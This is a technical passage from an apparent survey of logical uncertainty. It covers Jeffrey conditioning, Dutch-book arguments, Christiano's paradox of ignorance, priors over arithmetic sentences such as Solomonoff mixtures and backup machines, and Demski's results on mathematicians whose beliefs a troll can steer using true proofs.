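If one gives up only certainty, the result is a rule now known as Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose a look at a piece of cloth in poor light moves the probability that it is red to q. The new probability of any other claim A is then

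P′(A) = q × P(A | red) + (1 − q) × P(A | not red).

According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, ordinary conditioning is appropriate when experience brings a new certainty and leaves conditional beliefs unchanged, and Jeffrey denied that these conditions always hold.

The forecaster's change does not fit even Jeffrey's rule, at least when we apply the rule to the next bit, because the rule keeps beliefs conditional on that bit fixed. With two hypotheses, the forecaster gives a probability of 0.51 that the next bit, if it is a 0, will be followed by a 1. With three hypotheses, it gives 0.98. Demski calls changes of this kind fluid rather than rigid, and argues that the Dutch book shows only that your update must be rigid if you know how you are going to update.

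Jeffrey arrived at fluid updates by discarding assumptions that seemed unjustified. Demski finds this motive puzzling and prefers another, logical uncertainty. A program follows a fixed rule, but it often can't predict what a computation will return until the computation finishes. So it may be unable to predict its own prices even though its code determines them. This is the best answer to the worry that van Fraassen's reply doesn't cover machines, but it fails when the program can predict its prices, as with the free tickets.

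A rational reasoner may change its mind in almost any way, but its probability for each claim must converge over time. If the probability keeps crossing some value forever, with swings of at least a fixed size, a bookmaker can repeatedly buy tickets on the claim from the reasoner when they are cheap and sell them back when they are expensive.

Conditioning does not guarantee that a reasoner's beliefs settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner gives probability 1/2 each to the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between the hypotheses. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the probability of the "2/3" hypothesis is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves it to either 1/3 or 2/3. A bookmaker can therefore keep buying $1 bets on that hypothesis from the reasoner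 at 33 cents and selling them back at 67.

A defender of conditioning can reply that this reasoner was certain the coin was not fair, so the trouble arises only in a world it had ruled out. The defender can also add more hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), works for a coin of any bias. But if the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, the rule's forecasts swing between about 0.17 and 0.83 forever. Demski thinks the reply cannot work in general, because the actual world is too large to be on any reasoner's list of hypotheses. Whether some broad prior would always converge remains open. Still, the original example weakens the case for conditioning as the only safe policy, because the reasoner who conditions is the one who loses money.

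### Representing the change as conditioning

A less radical response is to say that the forecaster did condition, but on a proposition it had no words for. The theorem of Diaconis and Zabell covers a single change of this kind, and Huttegger extends it to the whole set of changes a reasoner might undergo. If the possible new distributions are P_1, …, P_n, then the reasoner can count as learning which of n extra propositions is true exactly when there are weights B_i, adding up to 1, such that

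P(ω) = Σ B_i P_i(ω)

for every possibility ω. The proof simply builds the larger space. It pairs each possibility ω with each label i and gives the pair probability B_i P_i(ω). Conditioning on label i then produces P_i, and ignoring the labels gives back P.

For the next bit, the forecaster who does not know which program is coming has the following larger space.

| | Program predicts 0 | Program predicts 1 | Total |
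|---|---|---|---|
| Next bit is 0 | 0.466 | 0.016 | 0.482 |
| Next bit is 1 | 0.016 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.518 | 1 |

Conditioning on "the program predicts 0" gives 0.466 / 0.482, or about 0.97. The condition on the weights is the same averaging rule that kept the uninformed bookmaker from making a profit, so the theorem and the betting argument rule out the same belief changes. Both rule out the change for the infinite sequence, because the old probability that the bits alternate forever is zero, which cannot be an average of 0.94 and other non-negative numbers unless 0.94 gets no weight. The bookmaker exploits this failure with the free tickets.

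A change can pass the test and still be unreasonable. A forecaster could toss a coin and move its price from 48 cents to 66 on heads and to 30 on tails, although the coin has nothing to do with the bits. Since 48 is the average of 66 and 30, the change counts as conditioning in a larger space. Huttegger accepts this limit. The extra propositions may be only mathematical artefacts, so although rational learning requires them, their existence doesn't show that the evidence is sound.

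The representation also cannot guide anyone, because one can construct it only after finding the new probability. In ordinary conditioning, one starts with the evidence and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability. Here the forecaster finds 0.97 by running a program, and someone else can then design a proposition that yields 0.97 when conditioned on, so the change satisfies Bayes' rule even though the forecaster did not use the rule to make it.

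### The agent that knows too much to learn

Christiano's objection concerns evidence rather than bets. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), his work on non-omniscient reasoning aimed to produce a practical algorithm for giving probabilities to sentences of logic and updating them on observations. He wanted observations of the physical world, such as the answer displayed by a machine that checks a formula, to count as evidence about mathematics. In section 6.1.5 of the report, Christiano describes a difficulty with using such evidence, the paradox of ignorance.

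Let φ(x) be a statement that a computer can check for any number x. Suppose that φ(x) is true for every x, but the axioms do not prove the general claim "for all x, φ(x)". Two agents with the same axioms want to judge this claim. They approximate the same logical prior, but one has far more computing power. Both can use a machine that works out whether φ(x) is true, taking longer for larger x.

The weaker agent has proved none of the instances, so each answer from the machine is new evidence for the general claim. The stronger agent has already proved φ(x) for small x and gives those instances probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It has to wait until the machine reaches large x to get any evidence.

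A toy prior shows how large the difference can be. Give the general claim a probability of 0.1, and suppose that if it is false, each instance is true with chance 1/2, independently of the others. An agent that conditions on n true instances gives the general claim a probability of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^−n).

The weaker agent's probability for the general claim is 0.18 after one instance, 0.78 after five and 0.99 after ten. Suppose that the stronger agent has proved the first ten instances, and that its way of updating on proofs left its probability for the general claim at 0.1. It then needs ten further instances to reach 0.99. If the machine takes 2^x seconds to check x, the weaker agent reaches 0.99 in about 34 minutes. The stronger one, which can skip the first ten numbers, needs a little over 24 days.

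The argument assumes that the proofs did not change the probability of the general claim. Some priors do behave this way, including the coin-tossing rule from the opening section if it settles the general claim before the instances. It then accepts the claim with probability 0.1 whether or not the ten instances are axioms. Demski's prior falls somewhere in between. Suppose the process draws with equal chances from 22 sentences: the general claim, ten of its instances and the negations of all eleven. With nothing proved, the general claim has a probability of about 0.09, because a false instance can rule it out before it is drawn. Once the instances are axioms, only the order of the claim and its negation matters, and the probability rises to 1/2.

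| Prior | General claim at the start | After conditioning on ten instances | With ten instances built in as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy prior, general claim settled first | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Demski's process, 22 sentences | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The scenario gives a reason to worry about second updates, but Christiano did not prove that every reasonable way of taking account of proofs wastes evidence, and Demski's prior wastes less of it than the coin-tossing rule. Demski's post *the two update problem part 2* cites the paradox as a sign that departing from Bayesian updates will cause trouble.

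### Is the stronger agent right to stay unmoved?

Oldenziel's *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that there may be no paradox. The stronger agent knows reasons why the small instances are true, and these reasons leave less for the general claim to explain. If a lemma shows that φ(x) holds for all numbers up to ten but has no bearing on larger ones, the ten instances look like poor evidence about the eleventh.

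The argument is weaker if the agent found a separate proof for each number. A reply posted below Oldenziel's argues that when unrelated reasons keep turning up for one instance after another, their agreement itself starts to need an explanation. Another reader considers the simplest case, in which the agent's reasons are direct calculations of φ(x). If nobody selected the numbers to mislead, the results should support the general claim just as the machine's answers would. This seems right, because a calculation is no worse as evidence when the agent does it than when a separate machine does. Oldenziel agreed that true instances should raise confidence even in an agent that has other grounds for believing them.

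Oldenziel also wants an agent's final opinion not to depend on the order in which it learns things, and proposes the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages what each fact adds over all possible orders of learning the facts. In the example of the ten instances and the lemma that explains them, learning the instances first raises the probability of the general claim from 0.1 to 0.99, and the lemma then brings it back down to 0.1. If the lemma comes first, neither fact changes anything. The Shapley value is therefore about +0.45 for the instances and −0.45 for the lemma. But Shapley values always add up to the total change, which here is zero. They divide that change fairly among the facts but don't answer the original question of how large it should be.

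Another doubt, also raised in the reply to Oldenziel, is whether the stronger agent is better informed in any precise sense. If it had only conditioned on the instances, it would have given the general claim a probability of 0.99. To make the instances certain while holding the claim at 0.1, its update had to change the conditional probabilities too. The weaker agent thinks that ten true instances would make the claim almost certain, and the stronger one disagrees. A further question in the reply is whether, under a reasonable measure of accuracy, a more accurate prior can lead to less accurate beliefs after both agents see the same evidence.

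With the toy prior, the weaker agent can end up with more accurate probabilities than the stronger one. The total log loss on the general claim and its first twenty instances, all of which are true, starts at 20.6 bits for the weaker agent and 11.9 for the stronger one. After the machine has confirmed the first ten instances, the weaker agent's loss is below 0.1 bits, while the stronger agent's is still 11.9. So besides being accurate, an agent's probabilities have to be connected in a way that lets it learn.

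### Evidence that nobody ever predicted

Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* treats the paradox as a variant of Glymour's problem. In this variant, the old evidence is part of the prior, as if everyone had always known Mercury's orbit without ever looking through a telescope. The usual Bayesian answer, retroactive credit, requires a time before the evidence was known. In the toy case, the first ten instances would have had probability 1 under the general claim and 1/1024 under its rivals, but the stronger agent's prior already contains the instances, so the agent never has occasion to compare these predictions.

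Giving the general claim retroactive credit for the proved instances anyway has a further danger in mathematics. A program presented as a newly found pattern in the primes could contain a standard method for computing them, and would then get every prime right. Demski notes that the length penalty, which guards against programs fitted to random bits, won't rule this out because the definition of the primes is short. Such a program should get credit for predicting primes, but it doesn't provide the kind of insight mathematicians seek when they test a conjecture.

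Lewis and Teller's Dutch book shows more directly what is wrong with the stronger agent. Before it found its proofs, the agent gave the ten instances a joint probability of about 0.101 and the general claim a probability of 0.99 conditional on them, but it planned to leave the claim at 0.1 even if it proved them all. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on the general claim for 99 cents and agrees to cancel the sale if any of the ten instances is false. If all ten are true, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 10 cents. With a side bet on the instances, as in Talbott's example, the agent loses about 9 cents whatever its proofs show. The bets can be settled without finding out whether the general claim is true, because the agent sells back its only ticket on it.

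Here the bookmaker needs no knowledge that the agent lacks. He doesn't have to know which instances are true, only that the agent, following its rule, ignores them when it prices the general claim. The agent can know this about itself, so the excuse for the forecaster's 48 cents doesn't apply. Before the proofs, the agent had already assigned probabilities that implied how much the instances would matter, and it then disregarded them.

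Christiano suggested several ways out of the paradox. One is that when a good approximation proves an instance of the general claim, it might raise the claim's probability by as much as conditioning would if the machine displayed that instance. In the toy prior, each proof would have to double the odds of the general claim, which start at 1 to 9 and would reach 1,024 to 9 after ten proofs. The stronger agent would then give the claim a probability of 0.99 before using the machine, and its extra computing power would be an advantage again.

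Demski warns that this is harder than it sounds. The factor of two assumes that instances of a false claim are like coin tosses, and each proof bears on many general claims at once. A proof of φ(7) supports "φ(x) for all x", "φ(x) for all odd x", and "φ(x) for all x up to a million, but not beyond". To work out how much probability each claim should gain, the agent has to track how probable φ(7) would have been without the proof.

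## Starting ignorant of logic and conditioning on proofs

If an agent's prior contained no logic, a proof would be evidence like any other, and the agent would condition on it. The agent could then keep track of how probable φ(7) would have been without its proof. Demski looked for such a prior because it would let an agent treat new axioms and new proofs the same way.

The possibilities are assignments of "true" or "false" to every sentence. Each sentence, even a compound one, gets its own truth value, so an assignment may make A true and "A or B" false. Let L be the set of assignments that respect logic and the axioms of arithmetic, and let L_t be the larger set that the agent has not ruled out by stage t of its search for proofs. As the search continues, L_t shrinks towards L. If P(L) is positive, P(A | L_t) converges to P(A | L) for every sentence A, whatever order the proofs arrive in.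 The plan therefore needs a prior that gives L a positive probability, and it is hard to find one that a program can also approximate.

### A fair coin for every sentence

The simplest candidate prior settles every sentence by a separate fair coin toss. Proving a single sentence then doesn't change the probabilities of the others, so the agent learns about other sentences only from proofs that connect them. If it proves that φ implies a fresh sentence ψ, meaning one that no earlier proof has involved, the odds of φ halve, as with the infinite lists of axioms in the section on Demski's prior. If it proves instead that a fresh sentence implies φ, the odds of φ double.

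| Number of proofs | P(φ) if φ implies each fresh sentence | P(φ) if each fresh sentence implies φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

There are always new sentences to use, because φ implies "φ or χ" for every χ, and "φ and χ" implies φ. After h halvings and d doublings, the odds of φ are 2^(d−h) to 1. So, as with those lists of axioms, the order of the proofs determines where the probability of φ goes, even if every search eventually finds every proof. The probability can never converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because another proof will always double or halve the odds.

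The problem arises because this prior gives L probability zero. After n proofs of each kind, only 2^−n of the original probability remains.

*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* (Garrabrant, 2015) uses the same halving to prove the theorem described earlier. That proof has to construct a theory that causes trouble, but with the coin prior, logic alone causes it.

The coin prior avoids Christiano's paradox of ignorance, in which an agent that had proved ten instances of a general claim learned less than an agent that read them off a machine. Under the coin prior, both agents condition on the same facts and reach the same probability. But that probability is a disappointing 1/2, the same as before either agent connected the claim to its instances. Each proof that the claim implies an instance halves the claim's odds, so ten proofs lower them to 1 to 1,024. Learning that an instance is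 true doubles the odds, so ten true instances only undo the drop.

Demski attributed the problem to an overly simple prior. As an agent finds more proofs connecting φ to other sentences, each new proof should matter less. A prior that allows for patterns behaves this way. Suppose it gives half its probability to the hypothesis that all the sentences are independent coin flips, and half to the hypothesis that every χ is true whenever φ is true. After n proofs of the form "φ implies χ", each for a different χ, the odds of φ are 1/2 + 2^−(n+1) to 1. The probability of φ falls from 0.50 to 0.43, 0.38 and 0.36, and approaches 1/3. The later proofs have little effect because the second hypothesis already implies what they prove.

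### Solomonoff's mixture gives arithmetic probability zero

Solomonoff's mixture allows for every computable pattern, so it was the natural prior to try next. Let the nth bit of a sequence be 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. We can think of the mixture as a universal machine that reads random bits and writes truth values. P(L) is then the chance that the machine writes a full assignment in L.

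Demski argued that no machine fed random bits could be guaranteed to produce a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic. If one were, we could feed it only 1s and it would compute such an extension, which is impossible. This argument leaves open whether a machine could succeed with some probability above zero. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that the probability is zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a proof that uses a majority vote.

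Suppose the machine succeeds with probability 10%. Any other positive number would do. We could then write a program that judges sentences as follows:

1. Choose a length k such that the machine has at most a 12% chance of writing k bits that begin some assignment in L. This chance falls towards 10% as k grows, so such a length exists. There are only finitely many strings of length k, so the program can contain a list of the ones that begin an assignment in L.
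2. To judge the nth sentence, run the machine on more and more inputs, until inputs with a total probability of at least 8% have produced both a string on the list and an nth bit. This must happen eventually, because inputs with a total probability of 10% lead to full assignments.
3. Answer "true" or "false" by majority, counting each input by its probability.

This program answers "true" for every provable sentence. If it answered "false" for one, inputs with a total probability of at least 4% would have assigned "false" to a theorem, so they could not produce an assignment in L. The inputs that succeed would then have a total probability of at most 8%, which contradicts the assumption of 10%. By the same reasoning, the program answers "false" for every refutable sentence.

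But no program can do this. Let D be a program that gets a verdict on the sentence "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the verdict is "true" and 1 if it is "false". D always halts, so its output is provable in arithmetic. The sentence is therefore refutable if the verdict is "true" and provable if the verdict is "false". The verdict is wrong either way, so P(L) must be 0, and the formula for P(A | L) divides zero by zero.

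This result depends on the axioms of arithmetic. Without them, some consistent assignments are easy to compute. In a world that contains only one number, for instance, a program can check any sentence by trying that number. Solomonoff's mixture gives this assignment positive probability, so conditioning on pure logic is possible. But this conditioning isn't useful. The majority-vote proof needs only Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms that can establish what a halting program outputs, so the conditioned mixture would give probability zero to the conjunction of those axioms even though it is consistent. Demski's 2018 claim that every computable distribution gives consistency probability zero also holds only when the axioms of arithmetic are included.

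### Conditioning on one axiom a day

An agent could condition each day on the proofs it has found so far, which do have positive probability, rather than on all of L at once. Garrabrant and colleagues consider conditioning a universal mixture on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day, but reject the idea because the probability of the accumulated axioms must go to zero, "so the conditional probabilities may misbehave". The daily conditions must also include the logical relations between sentences. Conditioning on the axioms alone would never eliminate a program that prints only 1s, which makes every axiom true along with its negation.

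A hypothesis's probability can misbehave by oscillating forever, even when all the data are consistent with the hypothesis. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to "even-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random" and 1/2 to "odd-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random". If every bit turns out to be 0, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 1/3 after each odd-numbered bit and returns to 1/2 after each even-numbered one.

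For arithmetic, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) show in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* that the chance of writing the first k bits of an assignment in L falls to zero as k grows, at a rate that a program can bound. Specifically, a program can compute lengths f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, such that the chance of writing the first f(n) bits of an assignment in L is at most 2^−n.

Passing a limited check for contradictions is much easier. Given n, a program can search for a string of length f(n) that passes the check and print it, so the strings that pass have a total probability of at least some constant divided by n². At length f(n), consistent beginnings therefore make up at most n²/2^n of the surviving probability, up to a constant factor. For n = 30, n²/2^n is about one in a million. Nearly all the surviving probability belongs to strings that already contain a contradiction the check has not found, and the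 conditional probabilities mostly reflect what those strings happen to contain.

Logical inductors, covered in a later section, avoid this problem. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductors' limiting prices give positive probability to the whole of Peano arithmetic. This does not conflict with the majority-vote proof, because that proof needs probabilities that a program can approach from below, and a program can approximate the limiting prices but not from below.

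### Adding a halting oracle

Fallenstein suggested giving the machines in Solomonoff's mixture a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will halt. A machine with this device can determine whether a sentence is provable by checking whether a search for its proof will halt. It can then go through all sentences in order and make each one true unless that would contradict its earlier choices, which produces an assignment in L. Since a program of finite length controls the machine, the mixture gives that assignment positive weight. P(L) is therefore positive, so conditioning on logic is well defined and the order of proofs makes no difference in the limit.

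Demski described the new mixture as, in effect, a mixture of all approximable distributions, so it contains every approximable logical prior. But the mixture is too broad to be approximable itself.

To see why, suppose a program could approximate the mixture conditioned on L. A machine with the oracle could then calculate the mixture's conditional probabilities to any accuracy, because it could use the oracle to check whether the program's estimate will ever again move by more than a given amount. The machine goes through the sentences in order. Whenever a sentence and its negation are both consistent with the choices so far, it picks one to which the conditioned mixture gives at most two thirds of the remaining probability. The machine makes infinitely many such picks, because no finite set of choices settles all of arithmetic, so the joint probability of its choices shrinks to zero. But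 the machine's output is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so that probability must stay above some positive number.

This is Putnam's argument against computable predictors, applied one level higher. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) contains a closely related theorem, that no approximable measure is universal. The paper studies general Turing machines, which need no oracle but may change what they have already written. Demski treated them as equivalent to machines with a halting oracle.

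### Programs that list sentences

A less ambitious repair is to use programs that list sentences in any order as the hypotheses. Ordinary programs fail because they have to settle the sentences in a fixed order, and no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem. But a program can list all the theorems as it finds their proofs, so the new hypotheses include logic itself and logic with any extra axioms that a program can list.

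One can approximate this prior, like Demski's, by searching ever longer for contradictions. The method can also add to each list everything that follows from its contents. Then, if A implies B, every list that contains A also contains B, so P(A) is at most P(B).

What the method loses is completeness, because a program may list neither X nor its negation. Consider four programs of equal weight.

| What the program lists | After keeping only programs that list X | After removing contradictions and adding X |
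|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X, Y | X, Y |
| X implies not Y | – | X, not Y |
| not X | – | – |
| nothing | – | X |

At the start, X and "not X" each have probability 1/4, so they add up to only 1/2. This resembles Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability theory that lets some belief remain uncommitted. The two-update problem also returns in a new form, because conditioning on the fact that a program lists X gives Y a probability of 1, while the Dempster–Shafer method gives it 1/3. That method removes the programs that contradict X and adds X to the remaining lists.

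Demski also expected this prior to learn badly, because a program loses no weight for leaving sentences out. Suppose one program lists every instance of φ(x) and another, of equal weight, lists nothing. After the agent has proved a hundred instances, neither program has contradicted anything, so both keep their weight and φ(101) still has probability 1/2. In an ordinary mixture, the second program would have to give each instance some probability. If it gave 1/2 each time, its weight would now be 2^100 times smaller than the first program's.

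The modified Demski prior in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* fills the gaps by drawing more lists, but, as explained earlier, it keeps the original mismatch.

### Machines that revise their output

The last proposal came from either Garrabrant or Fallenstein. In this proposal, a backup machine writes a truth value for every sentence and may revise it later. Each position on its output tape has an edit mark, which starts at 0. The machine may change the entry at a position only while its mark is 0. The change sets that mark to 1 and resets the marks of all later positions to 0.

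These rules are just loose enough for a machine to write a consistent assignment in the limit. The machine starts with every sentence true and searches for contradictions. When it finds one among its first n values, it changes the nth value, unless the nth mark is already 1. In that case, both values of the nth sentence have led to a contradiction with the earlier values, so the earlier values must be inconsistent. The machine goes back to the nearest earlier place whose mark is 0 and changes the value there.

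Suppose the first three sentences are X, Y and Z, and the axioms imply that X is false and that Y and Z are true. If the machine finds the contradictions in the worst order, it makes seven changes.

| Values refuted (X, Y, Z) | Place changed | New values | Edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 | Z | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | Y | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 0 | Z | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
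| 1 0 1 | X | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | Z | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| 0 0 0 | Y | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | Z | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

The nth place can change at most 2^(n−1) times. The first place can change only once, and any later place can change once at the start and once more after each change to an earlier place, so the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The marks in the table count upwards in binary. Demski put the limit at n, reasoning that the nth mark can be reset that many times, but this is too low, since Z is in third place and changes four times in the table. For the hundredth sentence the limit is about 6 × 10^29, but it is finite, so every value eventually stops changing.

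The final assignment is consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many sentences and the machine would eventually find it. Demski's own, shorter argument uses a backup machine that starts with 0s everywhere and writes a 1 whenever a theorem-lister produces a sentence. This is not quite enough, because if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, both it and its negation stay at 0, which is inconsistent. The search that revisits earlier choices avoids this problem.

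So a mixture of all backup machines gives L positive probability. The mixture is also approximable, because a program can run more and more of the machines for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that currently make A true. Every machine has to give a value for every sentence, so none gains an advantage by leaving a sentence without one. Demski also described more powerful versions, whose marks can hold larger numbers or even infinite ordinals, so that the number of changes a machine is allowed need not be fixed at the start.

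### Can a program approximate the conditioned mixture?

Demski pointed out that the mixture could be approximable but stop being so after conditioning on L, and left open whether this happens. Nobody appears to have published an answer. But one can show that, for almost every choice of weights, a mixture of all backup machines is not approximable after conditioning on L.

Bienvenu and Porter prove that if a computable distribution gives a set like L a positive, computable probability, then conditioning on the set leaves the distribution computable. As a program rules out assignments, the surviving probability of each combination of truth values can only fall. If the program has the set's probability, it can calculate how much further each one can fall. The same reasoning works with "approximable" in place of "computable", so the conditioned distribution would be approximable if P(L) were.

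P(L) is the total weight of the machines whose final output is consistent, and it can be extremely hard to tell which machines those are. For any program p and any infinite list of theorems, some backup machine writes an otherwise consistent assignment but marks the kth theorem false until p has printed k symbols. Its final output is consistent only if p prints forever, and not even a halting oracle can decide in general whether a program does that.

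If P(L) were approximable, however, the oracle would be enough to decide whether a given machine's output is consistent. We could use it to calculate P(L) to any accuracy and to eliminate, one by one, the machines that end with a contradiction. Eventually the total weight of the remaining machines would exceed P(L) by less than the given machine's weight. If that machine still remained, its output would have to be consistent.

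If the conditional probabilities were approximable, it would be a coincidence. Let A be a sentence that the axioms leave open, and take a backup machine whose final output is consistent and makes A true. Giving this machine more weight raises P(L) by a known amount but does not change P(not A and L). If P(not A | L) were approximable both before and after the change, we could use the two values to approximate P(L), which is impossible. So P(not A | L) is approximable for at most one weight of that machine. The more powerful versions of backup machines have the same problem, because they include the simple ones.

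A narrower mixture, containing only machines that are certain to write consistent assignments, could avoid this because its P(L) is 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) builds an approximable prior of this sort by mixing finitely many complete theories of arithmetic, each starting from different empirical facts. The agent can condition this prior on observations, but conditioning it on logic changes nothing because the prior already includes logic.

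Mercier and colleagues also prove that a coherent distribution over arithmetic can be no better than approximable, since no program can approach one only from below or only from above. They doubt that such distributions are of any use to finite reasoners, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". They would prefer a reasoner to start with a computable prior and learn logic as it goes. One suggestion is to require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B, much as Garber proposed.

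Even a successful mixture of backup machines would have left some belief changes that come from computation rather than conditioning. If a machine with a tenth of the total weight finds a contradiction and changes X from true to false, the current estimate of P(X) falls by 0.1, although the agent has not conditioned on anything. Conditioning would determine which machines to keep, but those machines would still revise their outputs as they computed.

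Benson-Tilsen describes a similar gap in *Open problem*. He thinks logical induction solves much of logical uncertainty but doesn't make clear how to update on computations. He is concerned with agents that act on their beliefs. Before an agent learns a logical fact, it has to care about worlds in which the fact is false. Afterwards it may no longer care about them, so a calculation can change the agent's goals as well as its beliefs.

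## Choosing proofs to push a mathematician's beliefs around

An agent that can't condition on all of logic at once can still condition on each proof as it arrives. When the prior used a fair coin flip to assign each sentence a truth value, the order of the proofs determined how a probability moved. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski shows that a richer prior doesn't fix this problem if the prior is computable. He imagines a troll who shows a mathematician only valid proofs, but chooses them to move her belief in an unsettled conjecture up or down at will.

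### How true theorems can mislead

The simplest version of the argument is mainly Garrabrant's. It makes four assumptions about the mathematician:

- A program can calculate the probability P(A) that she gives to any sentence A of arithmetic.
- Her probabilities are coherent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned. She need not respect any other logical relation before she sees a proof of it.
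- She gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability zero.
- When she sees a proof of a theorem, she conditions on the theorem.

The troll can calculate the mathematician's probabilities and choose which theorem to prove to her next, but cannot lie. Let φ be a sentence she gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The troll starts by finding a theorem t for which P(t | φ) is at most 1/2. There must be one. If every theorem had a conditional probability above 1/2, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by calculating P(A | φ) for each sentence A and comparing it with 1/2. But no program can separate them, as the self-defeating program D in the last section showed. (If a program can calculate her probabilities only to within a margin of error, the troll may have to accept a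 theorem slightly above 1/2, which makes little difference.)

The troll then proves "φ implies t", which is a theorem because t is. As in Garrabrant's proof about infinite sets of axioms, conditioning on this implication at least halves the odds of φ. The mathematician's new probabilities satisfy the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat this with another theorem. To raise the probability of φ, the troll applies the same method to "not φ".

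Seven theorems are enough to lower the probability of φ from 50% to below 1%, and fourteen of the opposite kind can then raise it above 99%. The troll can continue like this forever, unless a proof moves the probability to exactly 0% or 100%.

Each step looks reasonable on its own. Demski compares it to learning the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this incredible may trust the axiom less. The troll, however, picks consequences that look doubtful but are theorems, so they hold whether or not φ does.

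The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the prior is computable. If a prior gave every theorem probability 1 from the start, the troll could not change its probabilities by proving theorems, but no program can compute such a prior. Coherence and the ban on zero probabilities only ensure that conditioning is possible and has the effect described.

### Conditioning on provability instead

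Demski earlier proposed conditioning on "t is provable" rather than on t. The agent's probabilities respect GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle "if p is provable, then p". A program can decide what follows from what in GLS, so a computable prior can respect all of it. This is possible partly because GLS treats any statement that begins with "for all" as a single block, so an agent that respects only GLS may not see that "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" are equivalent.

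Nearly the same trick works on this agent. The troll looks for a theorem t that the agent thinks is at least 50% likely to be refutable if φ is irrefutable. It then proves "φ implies t". If φ is refutable, "φ implies t" is provable whether or not t is refutable, so the proof rules out none of the cases where φ is refutable. If t is refutable and φ is not, "φ implies t" can't be provable, because its proof and the refutation of t would together refute φ. The odds that φ is irrefutable therefore fall by at least half. Since the agent believes that refutable sentences are false, P(φ) can never exceed the probability that φ is irrefutable, so P(φ) falls too.

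The troll can push the probability of φ both up and down only while the agent considers φ possibly provable and possibly refutable. Demski proves that some sentences stay in this condition forever. If none did, one could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting for one of the two probabilities to reach zero, which no algorithm can do. The troll can also insert its theorems into any existing sequence of proofs, so even an agent that eventually sees every theorem may have probabilities that keep returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

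The troll can make the agent almost certain of a falsehood that someone later refutes, so trolling matters even if one doesn't care what the agent believes about sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. Demski worries less about hostile outsiders than about agents that troll themselves, because an agent's own theorem-prover may happen to work through proofs in a misleading order.

A reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asked whether it would help if a proof of "not φ implies t" always followed the proof of "φ implies t". Together, the two proofs establish t. If the prior treats every sentence as a fair coin flip, the second proof cancels the effect of the first, and the probability of φ returns to 1/2 after each pair. Under other priors, t may be more probable given φ than given "not φ", so the probability of φ can still shift after each pair, and these shifts can add up.

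### A troll that needs no cunning

A follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), shows that a troll can succeed without more computing power than its victim, contrary to Demski's initial hope. Its troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, t_1, t_2, t_3 and so on, and proves "φ implies t_n" for each, regardless of the agent's probabilities.

The post treats the provability version, but the argument is simpler for an agent that conditions on the theorems themselves. The nth proof multiplies the odds of φ by

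P(t_n | φ and t_1 and … and t_(n−1)).

An agent that learns to predict the troll will bring these factors closer to 1. The product of all the factors is the probability, given φ, that every theorem of arithmetic is true. If this product were positive, the agent's prior would give positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of arithmetic. No computable prior can do that, by the majority-vote argument of the last section. So the product is zero, and the probability of φ approaches zero.

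This can happen to a good predictor if, for example, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. They approach 1, but the product of the first n is only 1/(n + 1). In the last section, a prior that allowed for one pattern kept the probability of φ from falling below 1/3, but no computable prior can allow for all of arithmetic in this way.

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the mathematician's mistake was to ignore where her information came from. A person who sees ten red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or was looking for red ones. Demski did not yet see how to build this into a prior.

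### Sentences as announcements

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, found a simple way to prevent this. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) and explains it with drawings in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). It starts from Demski's prior, which draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict the earlier ones. Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing sentence A, where μ(A) is positive for every sentence.

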